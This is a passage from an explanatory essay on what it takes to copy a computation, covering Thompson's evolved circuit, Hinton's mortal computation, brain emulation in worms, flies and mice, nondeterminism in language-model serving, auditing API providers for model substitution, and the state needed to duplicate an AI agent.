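Thompson started with 50 random files. A computer loaded each one onto the real chip, played both tones and scored how well the output distinguished them. Higher-scoring files were more likely to supply parts of the next generation, with a few random changes. After about 3,500 generations, the best circuit distinguished the tones almost perfectly.

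Thompson held cells at constant values to find out which ones the circuit needed. Most made no difference to the output, but fewer than forty did. A few of these had no chain of connections leading to the output. Holding most of these unconnected cells constant caused only small faults, such as stray pulses, but holding one of them constant seriously damaged the circuit's performance. Thompson suggested that the unconnected cells might act through the power supply or through electromagnetic effects between neighbouring parts.

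When Thompson loaded the best file into a different square of cells on the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The file was easy to copy bit for bit, but the circuit's behaviour also depended on physical details of the cells, which differ slightly from place to place. These details are a real example of an input missing from the diagram, like the imagined shared battery in the pole controller example.

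The circuit lost only part of its performance when it was moved, and further evolution soon restored it, although people sometimes retell the experiment as though the circuit worked in only one spot. In *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998), Thompson tested candidates on several chips under varied conditions, including different temperatures, and evolved a circuit that tolerated the variation. The first circuit depended on its surroundings because he had selected it in one place, where relying on local quirks carried no penalty.

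### Knowledge that dies with its device

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, proposed in *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022) that engineers might deliberately accept such dependence. Digital chips use extra energy to keep every signal clearly on or off, so the same weights give the same behaviour on any suitable machine, apart from small differences in arithmetic. Hinton calls this kind of computation immortal because losing any one machine does not destroy the knowledge. Copies can also learn from different data and then combine what they learned by averaging their weight changes.

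An analogue device can do the same multiplications with far less energy. If a voltage represents a signal and the conductance of a component represents a weight, the resulting current is their product. But no two components are exactly alike, and nobody knows precisely how each one responds. A learning procedure can work around these differences or even exploit them, as artificial evolution did in Adrian Thompson's experiment. Hinton calls this mortal computation, because the learned settings are then useful only in the device that learned them, and the knowledge is lost when that device breaks.

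Suppose a device has to subtract one input from another and multiply the difference by 1.2. It has two connections, and each multiplies its setting by its own hidden factor. The factors are 1.2 and 0.8 in device A, and 0.9 and 1.1 in device B.

| Device | Settings | Weights in effect | Output when both inputs are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, after learning | 1.0 and −1.5 | 1.2 and −1.2 | 0 |
| B, with A's settings | 1.0 and −1.5 | 0.9 and −1.65 | −0.75 |
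| B, trained on A's outputs | 1.33 and −1.09 | 1.2 and −1.2 | 0 |

Copying device A's settings exactly into device B gives B the wrong behaviour. B can learn the right behaviour by adjusting its own settings until its outputs match A's for various inputs. Hinton calls this distillation, and argues that mortal knowledge can pass between devices only in this way, because A's settings don't work in B and A's behaviour is the only other thing B can learn from. He thinks people teach one another similarly, since nobody can copy the strengths of one brain's connections into another.

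Distillation is slower than copying weights. If a network sorts pictures into 1,024 categories, the name of the right category conveys at most 10 bits. A teacher that gives its probability for every category provides 1,023 independent numbers per picture. For a picture of a van, for instance, these show that the teacher assigns "lorry" a much higher probability than "carrot". But a large network may have billions of weights, and the student learns about them only through the cases it sees. Like the imitation driver trained on recordings, it may go wrong in situations the teacher never demonstrated.

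Mortality in this sense depends on how much work it takes to copy the computation. An engineer who could measure the hidden factors in both devices could calculate B's settings directly, for example 1.0 × 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = 1.33. This is easy for two connections with fixed factors, but for a trillion connections whose factors drift with temperature and affect one another, measuring the factors might take more work than retraining. Hinton's argument doesn't apply to AI models that run on ordinary digital chips, because their weights have the same meaning on every machine.

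Computational functionalism holds that being conscious consists in carrying out the right computation, and people who expect to upload minds to computers usually rely on it. In *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024), Johannes Kleiner argues that if this view is true, the computation can't be one that a Turing machine performs, and must be mortal, meaning tied to the hardware that runs it. Moving a mind's program to another machine might then preserve its behaviour but not its consciousness. Chalmers's thought experiment about replacing neurons with chips suggests instead that consciousness would be preserved on any hardware with the same causal organisation.

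### Does the brain have a software layer?

Euan McLean, writing on the forum LessWrong, argues that the brain probably has no level of description that could serve as its software. He disputes the claim that a computer small enough to fit on Earth could produce a person's conscious experience by simulating their brain at normal speed. Such a computer couldn't track every atom, so it would have to use a simpler description of the brain. That description would have to include everything that determines the experience, and the brain's future at that level of description would have to be predictable without the details left out.

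A computer chip has a description of this kind. Anyone who knows the charges in its transistors and the incoming signals can predict what it will do next without following individual electrons. For a brain, the pattern of neurons firing may not be enough, because firing also depends on other things. ATP, which supplies cells with energy, also carries signals between brain cells. Outside the cells it breaks down into adenosine, which inhibits firing and seems to be a main cause of sleepiness. Neurotransmitters, temperature, blood flow and the glial cells around the neurons may all matter too.

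McLean also argues that evolution had no reason to keep software and hardware apart. People separate them in computers so that one machine can run many programs, but a brain only has to run one mind. Separation also takes extra energy. Because natural selection reuses whatever is already there, he expects the brain's levels to be entangled, like the code of a programmer who hurriedly adds features wherever they fit.

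One commenter replied that McLean's standard for an algorithm was too strict. You can't predict a sorting program's output without knowing the list it will sort, yet the program is still an algorithm. When someone looks up at the night sky, light from distant stars affects the brain, but nobody thinks a copy of the brain must contain the galaxy. Noise can also be an input. A program that estimates a quantity by random sampling might take its random numbers from a wind gauge. Repeating a run exactly would require simulating the air, but the program would still be in the computer.

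McLean accepted that algorithms may have inputs and that perfect closure is impossible. He thought closure comes in degrees, and he worried about systematic information from the level below. Suppose temperatures in a brain vary between 38 and 39 degrees. A simulation might work well enough with 38.5 degrees everywhere. If the brain uses the variation as a source of randomness, the simulation could draw random temperatures from the same range. McLean would call the description closed in both cases. But if the brain's work depends on the detailed pattern of heat, neither an average nor random values will be enough, and the simulation must also model the flow of heat.

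If an average temperature or a random source is enough, a copier can ignore the exact temperatures and still match the brain's probabilities. If the pattern of temperatures matters, it is part of the brain's state, and a copy without it is incomplete. The commenter expected anything systematic in the brain to have an understandable function, which a programmer could reproduce whatever chemistry was involved.

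Another commenter doubted that the evidence was strong enough to reject the description in terms of firing, since some of these chemical effects might be errors that a brain is better off without. McLean conceded that the case for each mechanism is tenuous, but thought it quite likely that at least one matters, because there are so many. With twenty independent candidates, each with a 10% chance of mattering, the chance that at least one matters would be 88%. But a modeller who discovered that adenosine matters could add it to the model. McLean's conclusion follows only if the necessary additions would be too many for any practical computer, and his list of mechanisms doesn't establish that.

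### States that nobody can copy

If the brain's behaviour depended on still finer detail, physics itself might prevent copying. The no-cloning theorem says that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Suppose that a device copies the states 0 and 1 correctly:

$$|0\rangle|\text{blank}\rangle \to |0\rangle|0\rangle, \qquad |1\rangle|\text{blank}\rangle \to |1\rangle|1\rangle.$$

A quantum system can also be in a combination of the two, such as $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt2$. Quantum evolution is linear, so what the device does to the combination follows from what it does to 0 and 1. It produces

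$$\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\big(|00\rangle+|11\rangle\big), \quad\text{whereas two copies would be}\quad \tfrac12\big(|00\rangle+|01\rangle+|10\rangle+|11\rangle\big).$$

If we measure both parts of what the device produced, the results always agree. With two real copies, they would disagree half the time. The theorem doesn't prevent us from copying ordinary files, because a file uses only states that a machine can reliably tell apart, and the device copies those perfectly. It also allows a quantum state to be moved to another place, as long as the original system doesn't keep it.

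In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), Aaronson considers what the no-cloning theorem could mean for people. The theorem would matter only if microscopic quantum events affected what somebody does, for example by determining whether a channel in a cell membrane opens and a neuron fires, and if reading the relevant states accurately enough to predict the person disturbed those states.

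Even then, if the events had known probabilities, a copy with its own random source would match the original's odds, as a second jittering pole controller does. Aaronson therefore suggests that some quantum states, undisturbed since the early universe, might be so unpredictable that nobody could assign them correct probabilities. He presents this as speculation that science could partly test, and asks whether the brain has a clean digital layer that shields its behaviour from such events. His question is close to McLean's, but concerns quantum states rather than chemistry.

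The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that quantum superpositions in neurons would last less than a trillionth of a second. This is a strong objection to theories in which the brain is a quantum computer, but a weaker one to Aaronson's suggestion, which requires only that a microscopic event occasionally have a large effect. Nobody has shown that such events would prevent people from being copied accurately enough for ordinary life. AI systems on digital chips already have the clean layer Aaronson asks about.

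### Worm, fly and mouse

By late 2026, nobody had turned a particular animal's brain into a program and shown that the program responded as that animal would. Researchers had combined some of the necessary parts, mostly in the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, the fruit fly and the mouse.

The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, but the map alone has not been enough to reproduce the animal. For *Neural Signal Propagation Atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how others responded. The signals often differed from what the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also influence one another through chemicals released outside their direct connections. *An Integrative Data-Driven Model Simulating C. elegans Brain, Body and Environment Interactions*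 (2024), by Zhao and colleagues, describes a model that connects 136 detailed model neurons to a simulated body in fluid. The model worm moved towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do, but the researchers had tuned its connections to fit measured activity, so it wasn't a direct copy of one worm.

The most publicised simulated fly came from the startup Eon Systems in March 2026. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* traces Eon's brain model, which has more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections, to work that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. The model's wiring came from electron-microscope images of thin slices of a fly's brain. Such images show where neurons connect but not what they were doing when the fly was alive, so the model has an estimate of the fly's program but no record of its state.

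Digitaltoo's *La mosca virtual con cerebro real* (2026) describes how Eon connected this brain to a simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, events such as contact with food are converted into currents in the model's sensory neurons. Each neuron adds up the signals it receives and fires when the total reaches a threshold. A few neurons that would carry commands out of the brain control turning, speed and feeding. A separate model supplies the visual signals. The virtual fly walks, cleans itself and eats.

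Cuarto Poder's *Un experimento revolucionario* explains that Eon couldn't trace the neurons that drive the legs because the scan covered only the brain. Eon instead linked the brain's signals to movement patterns from the body model. The connections also can't change with experience, so the virtual fly can't form long-term memories. Cuarto Poder gives the model's accuracy as 91%, while Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* gives 95% and says that it refers to movement. Futurism also quotes the 2024 paper's narrower claim that stimulating the model's taste neurons predicts which other neurons respond to tastes and are needed to start feeding. That is good evidence about one circuit, but neither percentage measures how closely the virtual fly's life resembles a real one's. When The Decoder reported on the project, Eon had not released the link between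 brain and body, so outsiders couldn't check how much of the behaviour came from the brain model and how much from the body model.

A simulated body can walk realistically even when it is connected to the wrong brain. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) deliberately sent signals from a simulated fly's body to a model of a worm's neural wiring, then trained an artificial network to translate the worm's motor signals into movements of the fly's legs. The simulated fly walked very realistically, although worms have no legs. They call the result biologically meaningless because the trained network could make up for a brain that had nothing to do with walking. In an assessment published with the paper, reviewers judged the evidence for this basic point solid but asked for more extensive analysis.

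Lifelike walking is poor evidence that a model contains the animal's own controller. Comparing networks with different wiring is more informative. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) used the fly's wiring as the structure of a network and trained it to move a simulated fly. This network learned faster and with smaller errors than networks with other structures. This suggests the wiring is useful for controlling a fly's body, but the training supplied much of what the wiring map leaves out.

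In September 2026 a new map of a male fly's central nervous system inspired many videos in which virtual flies seemed to play computer games. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined those whose code he could find. Most lacked a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly in the title appeared to hit blocks in time to music, but it had been trained heavily on one track, failed on others, and made little use of what it saw. It was more like a recording of a successful performance than a player. Mineault concluded that nobody had uploaded a fly.

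These flies provide little evidence about Thompson and Cosmelli's vat. They show that a virtual body can exchange signals with a simplified brain, but the argument for a substitute body rests mainly on blood, glands and metabolism, and none of the descriptions of the flies mentions these.

A mouse brain has about 70 million neurons, and nobody has mapped all its connections. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that a full map would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly to pay people to check the computer's tracing of the neurons. It estimates that better microscopy, coloured labels for individual neurons and automated checking could now reduce this to about five years and $100 million. Even a perfect map wouldn't show the neurons' activity or much of their chemistry, which would have to be measured separately.

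SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* reports that a team used the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku to simulate a typical mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion connections. The team built the model from databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't reproduce the memories or habits of any one mouse. Researchers can use it to study things like how a seizure spreads, and it shows that computers can handle models of this size.

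Another project modelled one living mouse from the outside. According to IT之家's *Claude Opus 5接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* (2026), a Chinese news report from December, the San Francisco startup Exin connected Anthropic's AI model Claude Opus 5 to a mouse in a virtual-reality chamber for three nights. The AI received the mouse's brain waves, muscle signals, movements and video, and chose what to show on four screens and what sounds to play. It simulated the mouse's response before each trial, then compared the simulation with what the mouse did and updated its model. It ran 2,185 trials on the third night alone.

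Exin's chief executive, Gabriel Ocana-Santero, said the predictions improved every night, but individual responses and new kinds of stimulus remained hard to predict. The results come from one mouse and have not been peer reviewed. Exin calls the model a digital twin, but it is closer to the look-alike pole controller, because it was built to match the original's responses without access to its program or state. The AI chose its own trials, so it could test the mouse where its model was uncertain, which isn't possible with a recording. But the model can't yet replace the mouse in a new environment, because it still has difficulty predicting responses to new stimuli.

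## Do exact copies of model weights behave identically?

A trained language model is easy to copy because its weights are stored as a file. At 16 bits each, 8 billion weights take up 16 gigabytes. Anyone who has the file can duplicate it and check the copy by comparing checksums, which are short strings of digits calculated from the whole file. SHA-256, a common method, has $2^{256}$ possible results, and changing a single bit of the file almost certainly changes the result, so two files with the same SHA-256 checksum are, for practical purposes, identical.

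Two services with identical weight files can answer the same question differently, and one service can give different answers to the same question asked twice. This is because the weights are only part of the program, and the output can also depend on the server's state.

### From a question to a word

When a user sends a model a request, the provider's software puts it into a template, often with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user may never see. A tokenizer then splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each with a number. If the template, system prompt or tokenizer differs, the same weights receive different input for the same request.

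The software combines these numbers with the weights, layer by layer, to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary. The number format determines how many digits the software keeps at each step. Some providers also quantize the weights, rounding them from 16 bits to eight or four to save memory. A quantized file has a different checksum but often the same model name.

Next, a sampling rule turns the scores into a choice. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

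$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

A low temperature favours the tokens with the highest scores, and at temperature zero the software takes the highest-scoring token. At higher temperatures it draws a token at random, using a pseudo-random generator started from a number called the seed. The software then adds the token to the text and repeats the process for the next one.

A fixed seed makes the random draw repeatable, but it doesn't fix the scores that go into the draw. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) separates these two sources of variation, which people often confuse. On most services, an exact copy of the weights doesn't always give the same answer even at temperature zero, where there is no draw.

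### Why the order of addition matters

In September 2025 an AI company traced most of this variation to the way computers add. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* starts from two sums that ought to be equal:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

Storing $10^{20} + 0.1$ exactly takes 22 digits, but a computer normally keeps about sixteen. Computing $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ therefore loses the 0.1 and gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1 because the large numbers cancel first. Thinking Machines Lab added the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different totals, all within $10^{-16}$ of the correct answer, zero.

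A language model's scores depend on a great many such additions. GPUs, the processors that run most large models, divide long sums among many cores. For the operations that produce a model's answers, the software normally sets the order of addition beforehand, although a popular explanation was that the order depended on which core finished first. When Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, every result had identical bits.

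The order of addition changes with the number of other people using the service. A server processes requests in batches because this is faster. In a large batch, each core can add up a whole sum by itself. In a small batch that would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial results. One user's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests arrived at the same moment, though not on their content. The batch size is an input missing from the diagram, like the pole controller's shared battery.

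The resulting errors are tiny, and most change nothing, but they matter when two tokens have almost equal scores. In BF16, a 16-bit format that many models use, neighbouring numbers between 8 and 16 are 0.0625 apart. If the two best tokens have exact scores of 12.55 and 12.53, the gap is smaller than one rounding step, and a different order of addition may reverse their ranking. The model then continues a different text, so later differences are no longer just rounding errors.

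Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how differences between runs spread in *LLM-42*. They ran 350 requests one at a time on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and then ran them again in changing batches. The two answers usually agreed for hundreds of tokens, and some agreed for all 512. But after the first mismatch, most pairs differed again almost immediately.

### A thousand answers about Feynman

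Thinking Machines Lab tested how much this affects a large model by sending the Feynman request 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B, an open model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 distinct answers, each 1,000 tokens long, and the most common appeared 78 times.

All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. After "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in", 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". Those eight answers could produce at most eight of the 80 distinct versions, so at least 72 versions came from the "Queens" answers, which diverged later.

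The researchers then replaced the three operations that involve long sums with "batch-invariant" versions, which add in the same order regardless of batch size. All 1,000 answers were then identical. The weights had not changed, so the earlier variation came entirely from the arithmetic.

The replacement was slower. On a smaller model, the first deterministic version took 55 seconds to generate 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens each, compared with 26 seconds for the ordinary software. Improving the attention routine, which relates each token to earlier ones, cut this to 42 seconds. Two widely used open-source serving programs, vLLM and SGLang, soon added deterministic modes based on the same idea. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes SGLang's.

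### Other ways to get a different sum

Work from 2026 shows that a fixed order across batch sizes isn't always enough. A server may also split a long prompt into chunks, process a text all at once or token by token, and reuse results from an earlier request. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested whether these choices changed any bit of the scores. On Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM's batch-invariant mode passed every test. On Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, it failed some tests of every kind. The table gives the number of comparisons on Gemma in which all bits matched. (The vLLM and SGLang rows are for an attention routine called FlashAttention 3.)

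| Serving program | Batch size | Prompt in chunks | All at once or by token | Reused results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM, ordinary | 70 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 3 of 14 |
| vLLM, batch-invariant | 193 of 296 | 0 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 11 of 14 |
| SGLang, deterministic | 206 of 296 | 70 of 90 | 5 of 384 | 10 of 14 |
| Vosti | 296 of 296 | 90 of 90 | 384 of 384 | 14 of 14 |

A mismatch here means that at least one score differed in at least one bit. Such a difference often leaves the chosen token unchanged, and Qin and colleagues don't regard every mismatch as a bug. But the table shows that a thousand identical answers from one model don't guarantee identical answers from another.

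Qin and colleagues also define what a deterministic server would have to do. Fix the weights, the number formats and everything about the hardware and software that affects the values. Let $\ell_k$ be the scores and $y_k$ the chosen token at position $k$ of the output, and let $s_0$ be the starting state of the sampler, including its seed. For any two requests, whatever else the server is doing,

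$$\text{prompt} = \text{prompt}' \ \text{ and } \ s_0 = s_0' \;\Longrightarrow\; (\ell_k, y_k) = (\ell'_k, y'_k)$$

at every position that both outputs reach. Their own serving program, Vosti, comes with a machine-checked proof that it meets this definition, provided that the compiler and a few other components work correctly. It also passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models.

Reusing earlier results gives the server a memory. An AI agent typically resends its whole transcript at each step, and the server saves time by keeping its intermediate results for the part it has already processed. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) measured the effect of this reuse on 80 tasks in which a model used software tools over several turns. The researchers sent requests one at a time, so that batches could not vary, and set the temperature to zero.

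With reuse switched off, repeated runs matched in every token and every reported probability, in all ten combinations of model and software tested. A run on another machine of the same type, with a different graphics driver version, matched an earlier run on all 80 tasks. With reuse switched on, one model's outputs differed from the recomputed ones on 37.4% of tasks at 16 bits and 82.5% at four bits. In an agent, a changed token may be part of a tool command, which then changes the tool's reply.

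When the researchers reset the stored results to their earlier condition, the runs that reused them also repeated exactly. So the server was deterministic, but its output depended on a state outside both the request and the weights. Copying only the weights omits that state, just as copying the pole controller's code without its previous reading does, although here the missing state usually changes the scores only slightly.

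### The price of exact repetition

A batch-invariant server gives repeatable outputs but runs more slowly. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode processed 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on their main workloads. Requiring determinism for one request also slowed the rest of the batch. With eleven requests running, the server produced 931 tokens per second in ordinary mode, but only 415 if one of them had to be deterministic.

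In their alternative, the server generates tokens in the usual fast way, then recalculates them in groups of a fixed size, which keeps the order of addition the same. If a recalculated token differs from the original, the server discards the original and everything after it, then continues from the recalculated token. In the same test with eleven requests, the server produced 911 tokens a second. *CoRun* (2026) instead pads the work so that the processor always receives batches of controlled sizes, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods.

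Getting identical results on different hardware is harder, because two types of GPU may split up the same sum differently even for a single request. Yuan and colleagues, in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), ran models at temperature zero under twelve combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With BF16 arithmetic, accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems varied by up to 9% and the length of answers by up to 9,000 tokens. For reproducible results, they recommend 32-bit arithmetic, whose rounding steps are 65,536 times finer than BF16's. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) presents versions of the most compute-intensive operations that give identical bits on different types of GPU.

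These are engineering problems because we can record each cause and hold it constant: the number format, the order of addition, the batch size and the contents of the cache. Copying Hinton's analogue devices would instead require measuring hidden quirks in the hardware. Exact repetition makes the service slower, so whether it is worthwhile depends on what the user needs it for.

### One model name, several services

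Most users can't control any of these choices. They pay for a model by name and exchange text with it through an API, which connects their software to the provider's. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran open models on five serving programs with the same weights, sampling settings and hardware. Changing only the program moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. The arithmetic differences described above were part of the cause, but the programs also had different defaults for adjusting token scores before choosing a token. These defaults are designed to change the odds of each answer, so they can raise or lower average performance much more than rounding usually does.

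According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), *Model Equality Testing* (Gao et al., 2024) found that 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave answers statistically incompatible with the published weights. Quantized weights, an extra system prompt or a faulty setting could each cause such a difference, so the result doesn't mean that the 11 providers were cheating.

A provider can also serve its own model badly by accident. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that affected its Claude models in August and September of that year. Anthropic attributed all three to the infrastructure around the models, which it runs on chips from Amazon, NVIDIA and Google.

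The first fault sent some short Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for very long texts. At first it affected 0.8% of such requests, but a routine change in how the company spread its traffic raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, its programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some people had much worse service than others. The second fault, on the Google chips, occasionally gave a high probability to absurd tokens, and a few people who asked questions in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the answer.

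The third fault was in the compiler, the program that translates code for the chip. A fast method for finding the most probable tokens sometimes failed to return the most probable one, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The error also depended on which operations ran before or after it, and on whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic admitted that its usual evaluations missed the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. It said it would start running quality checks continuously on the live service.

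According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, a later drop in quality came from three changes to Claude Code and related products, not from how the company ran its models. The API was unaffected, so customers who used the model directly and those who used it through Claude Code had different experiences of the same weights.

### Checking which model answered

A customer can't calculate the checksum of a file on a provider's computer. But if the model's weights are public, the customer can run a trusted copy and compare its answers with the provider's. Comparing single answers isn't very informative, because two servers running the same model can give different answers. *Model Equality Testing* therefore uses a two-sample test to check whether two collections of answers could plausibly have come from the same source. One common method repeatedly mixes the two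 collections together, splits the result at random, and counts how often the random groups differ at least as much as the original collections.

A provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model is harder to detect if it does so on only some requests. Suppose the real model begins its answer to a question with "Yes" half the time, and the substitute does so 80% of the time. If the provider always uses the substitute, about eleven answers are enough for the 30-point gap to reach two standard errors. If it uses the substitute for one request in ten, the share of "Yes" is 53%. The gap is then a tenth as large, so the same confidence takes a hundred times as many answers, or about 1,100.

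To detect a substitute model, *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be unlikely to write at any temperature. Its false-alarm rate was never above 6.9% on 26 honest services. When a substitute handled 10% of requests, it detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. *One Token Is Enough* keeps the cost down by comparing answers that are only one token long.

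An honest provider can fail a test of this kind if it adds its own system prompt, which may change the wording of every answer. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProv*, therefore compare the tools that models call instead of the text they write. Their test detected every substitution among 630 pairs of models, and wrongly flagged a provider with an added system prompt 7% of the time. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider can recognise unusual test questions and send only those to the real model. Test questions that look like ordinary traffic are therefore the safest.

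Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one, because a match covers only the questions in the sample. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) gives this warning after applying two kinds of test to "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers of well-known models. Output text also can't reveal some kinds of fraud, such as charging for more tokens than the model processed. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers instead supply evidence about the computation itself, without revealing their weights. An auditor need not check every request, because a provider gains little unless it cheats on a substantial share of them. If it cheats on 10% of requests, 50 random checks have about a 0.5% chance of missing every instance.

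### One answer or the odds of each answer

Whether two servers count as faithful copies of each other depends on the standard, because rounding can break a bit-for-bit match while barely changing the probabilities. Take the two tokens with scores of 12.55 and 12.53, and suppose that no other token has a real chance. At temperature one, the first token has a probability of 50.5%. If rounding swaps the scores, its probability falls to 49.5%, a difference that would take tens of thousands of answers to detect. At temperature zero, the same swap changes the choice every time.

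Average results can hide such changes. When *Same Request, Different Answer* tested school mathematics problems with and without reused results, some answers went from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in overall accuracy. For a person who wants help with homework, the two ways of running the model are equally good. A quantized model or a different sampling default may also shift the averages, and repeating the test won't remove that difference.

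Researchers who want to reproduce a published score usually need only the same probabilities and enough runs to estimate them. They need an exact match to tell whether a small software change had any effect, because otherwise rounding could also explain a difference. The study of reused results makes this check possible by publishing its model checksums, software versions and launch settings along with the logs.

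Exact agreement can matter in training too. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trying out answers and receiving rewards, and developers often use one program to generate the answers and another to update the weights. The two programs can assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer even when their weights are identical. In one experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, this mismatch caused training to collapse. Either making the two programs agree to the last bit or applying a standard statistical correction prevented the collapse. vLLM's *IsoExec* (2026) continues this work by running the model the same way for both jobs.

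Exact reproducibility is especially useful to auditors. If a provider records the full configuration and runs the model deterministically, an auditor with the same weights can repeat a request and treat even a one-bit difference in the output as evidence that the original run didn't match the provider's description. Without determinism, the auditor has to compare distributions of outputs, which takes many requests and leaves some doubt.

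Rare failures are the hardest to investigate. Suppose a model wrote a command that deleted a customer's files, and that it does this in one run out of 1,000. An investigator who reruns the same prompt 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it. If the investigator has the weights and the recorded text, feeding the recorded answer back into the model and reading off the probability of each token is quicker. This shows how likely the command was, even if no rerun produces it. A very low probability under the stated weights and settings would be a reason to look for a serving fault like Anthropic's lost tokens. But the investigator needs the exact prompt the model received, including any hidden instructions and, for an agent, anything its memory and tools had added.

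## What must be saved to duplicate or restore an AI agent?

Suppose a company has an AI agent spend a week reading suppliers' emails, filing their invoices, answering their questions and paying what is due. On Friday the company wants a second agent to share the work, and a backup in case the server fails. Ordinary use doesn't change the model's weights, so whatever the agent has learned about the company is stored elsewhere, and copying only the weights would leave it out.

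### The parts of a working agent

A language model only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its prompts, memory and tools and carries out its actions. At each step, the harness sends the model the conversation so far, called the context. Notes the agent will need later go into a stored memory. The agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with its own files and programs.

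| Part | Example on Friday | What a second agent needs |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Unchanged since Monday | A copy of the file, or access to the same service |
| Harness | Prompts, tools, a rule that large payments need approval | A copy |
| Context | The emails and tool results of the current task | A copy |
| Stored memory | A note that one supplier often sends corrected invoices | A copy |
| Files | Invoices and a spreadsheet of payments | A copy |
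| Running processes | A half-finished import into a database | A snapshot of the computer's memory, or a restart |
| Credentials | A password for the bank | A password of its own |
| Open connections | A logged-in session at the bank | A new connection |
| People and other systems | The bank's ledger, a supplier who expects a call | No copy is possible |

A password is easy to copy, but if two agents use the same one, the bank can't tell which of them made a payment. An open connection is harder to copy. The bank's computer keeps its own record of the session, which allows for only one partner, so copying the agent's end doesn't create a second session.

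The bank and the suppliers are part of the agent's environment, so a copy of the agent is complete without them, just as a copy of the pole controller is complete without the pole. But the agent's context and notes contain claims about the bank, such as "invoice 417 is unpaid", that were true when the agent wrote them. A faithful copy will act on these claims as the original would have, even if they are no longer true.

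Designers can limit how much of an agent's state is hard to save. *TenonAgent* (2026) describes a system that shuts down an agent's sandbox between actions to free memory and rebuilds it later, but only if the system can rebuild everything in the sandbox. The conversation and the record of progress must be stored outside the sandbox, each action must start as a fresh process, and files that later actions need must be in designated folders. No later action may depend on an open connection or a program left running. If the agent has started a background server that it still needs, TenonAgent does not shut down the sandbox.

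### Two copies, one mailbox

Suppose the company duplicates the agent at noon on Friday, giving the second agent the same context, memory, files and password. The two are identical at that moment. They would keep producing identical outputs if they received identical inputs and the server repeated its arithmetic exactly.

Two copies of an agent that share a mailbox won't receive identical inputs for long. Suppose the first copy opens a new email, and the mail server marks it as read. A second later, the second copy asks for unread mail and gets none. Their contexts now differ, and each later step adds to the difference. Each copy is also part of the other's environment, since what one does to the mailbox changes what the other finds there.

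The more alike the copies are, the more likely they are to interfere with each other. Both have a note that invoice 417 is due. If both check the ledger before either has paid, each finds no payment and sends one, so the supplier is paid twice. Each copy has followed the original's procedure, which was safe only because nobody else was paying the invoices.

For this reason, a good duplicate of an agent may have to differ from the original. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for software that runs AI agents, gives a duplicated agent a new identity and discards any actions the original was about to take. It rechecks the copy's permissions and removes any that have expired or been revoked, that allow only a limited number of uses, or that newly overlap with others. It also counts the copy's budget against the original's, so duplicating an agent doesn't double the total budget.

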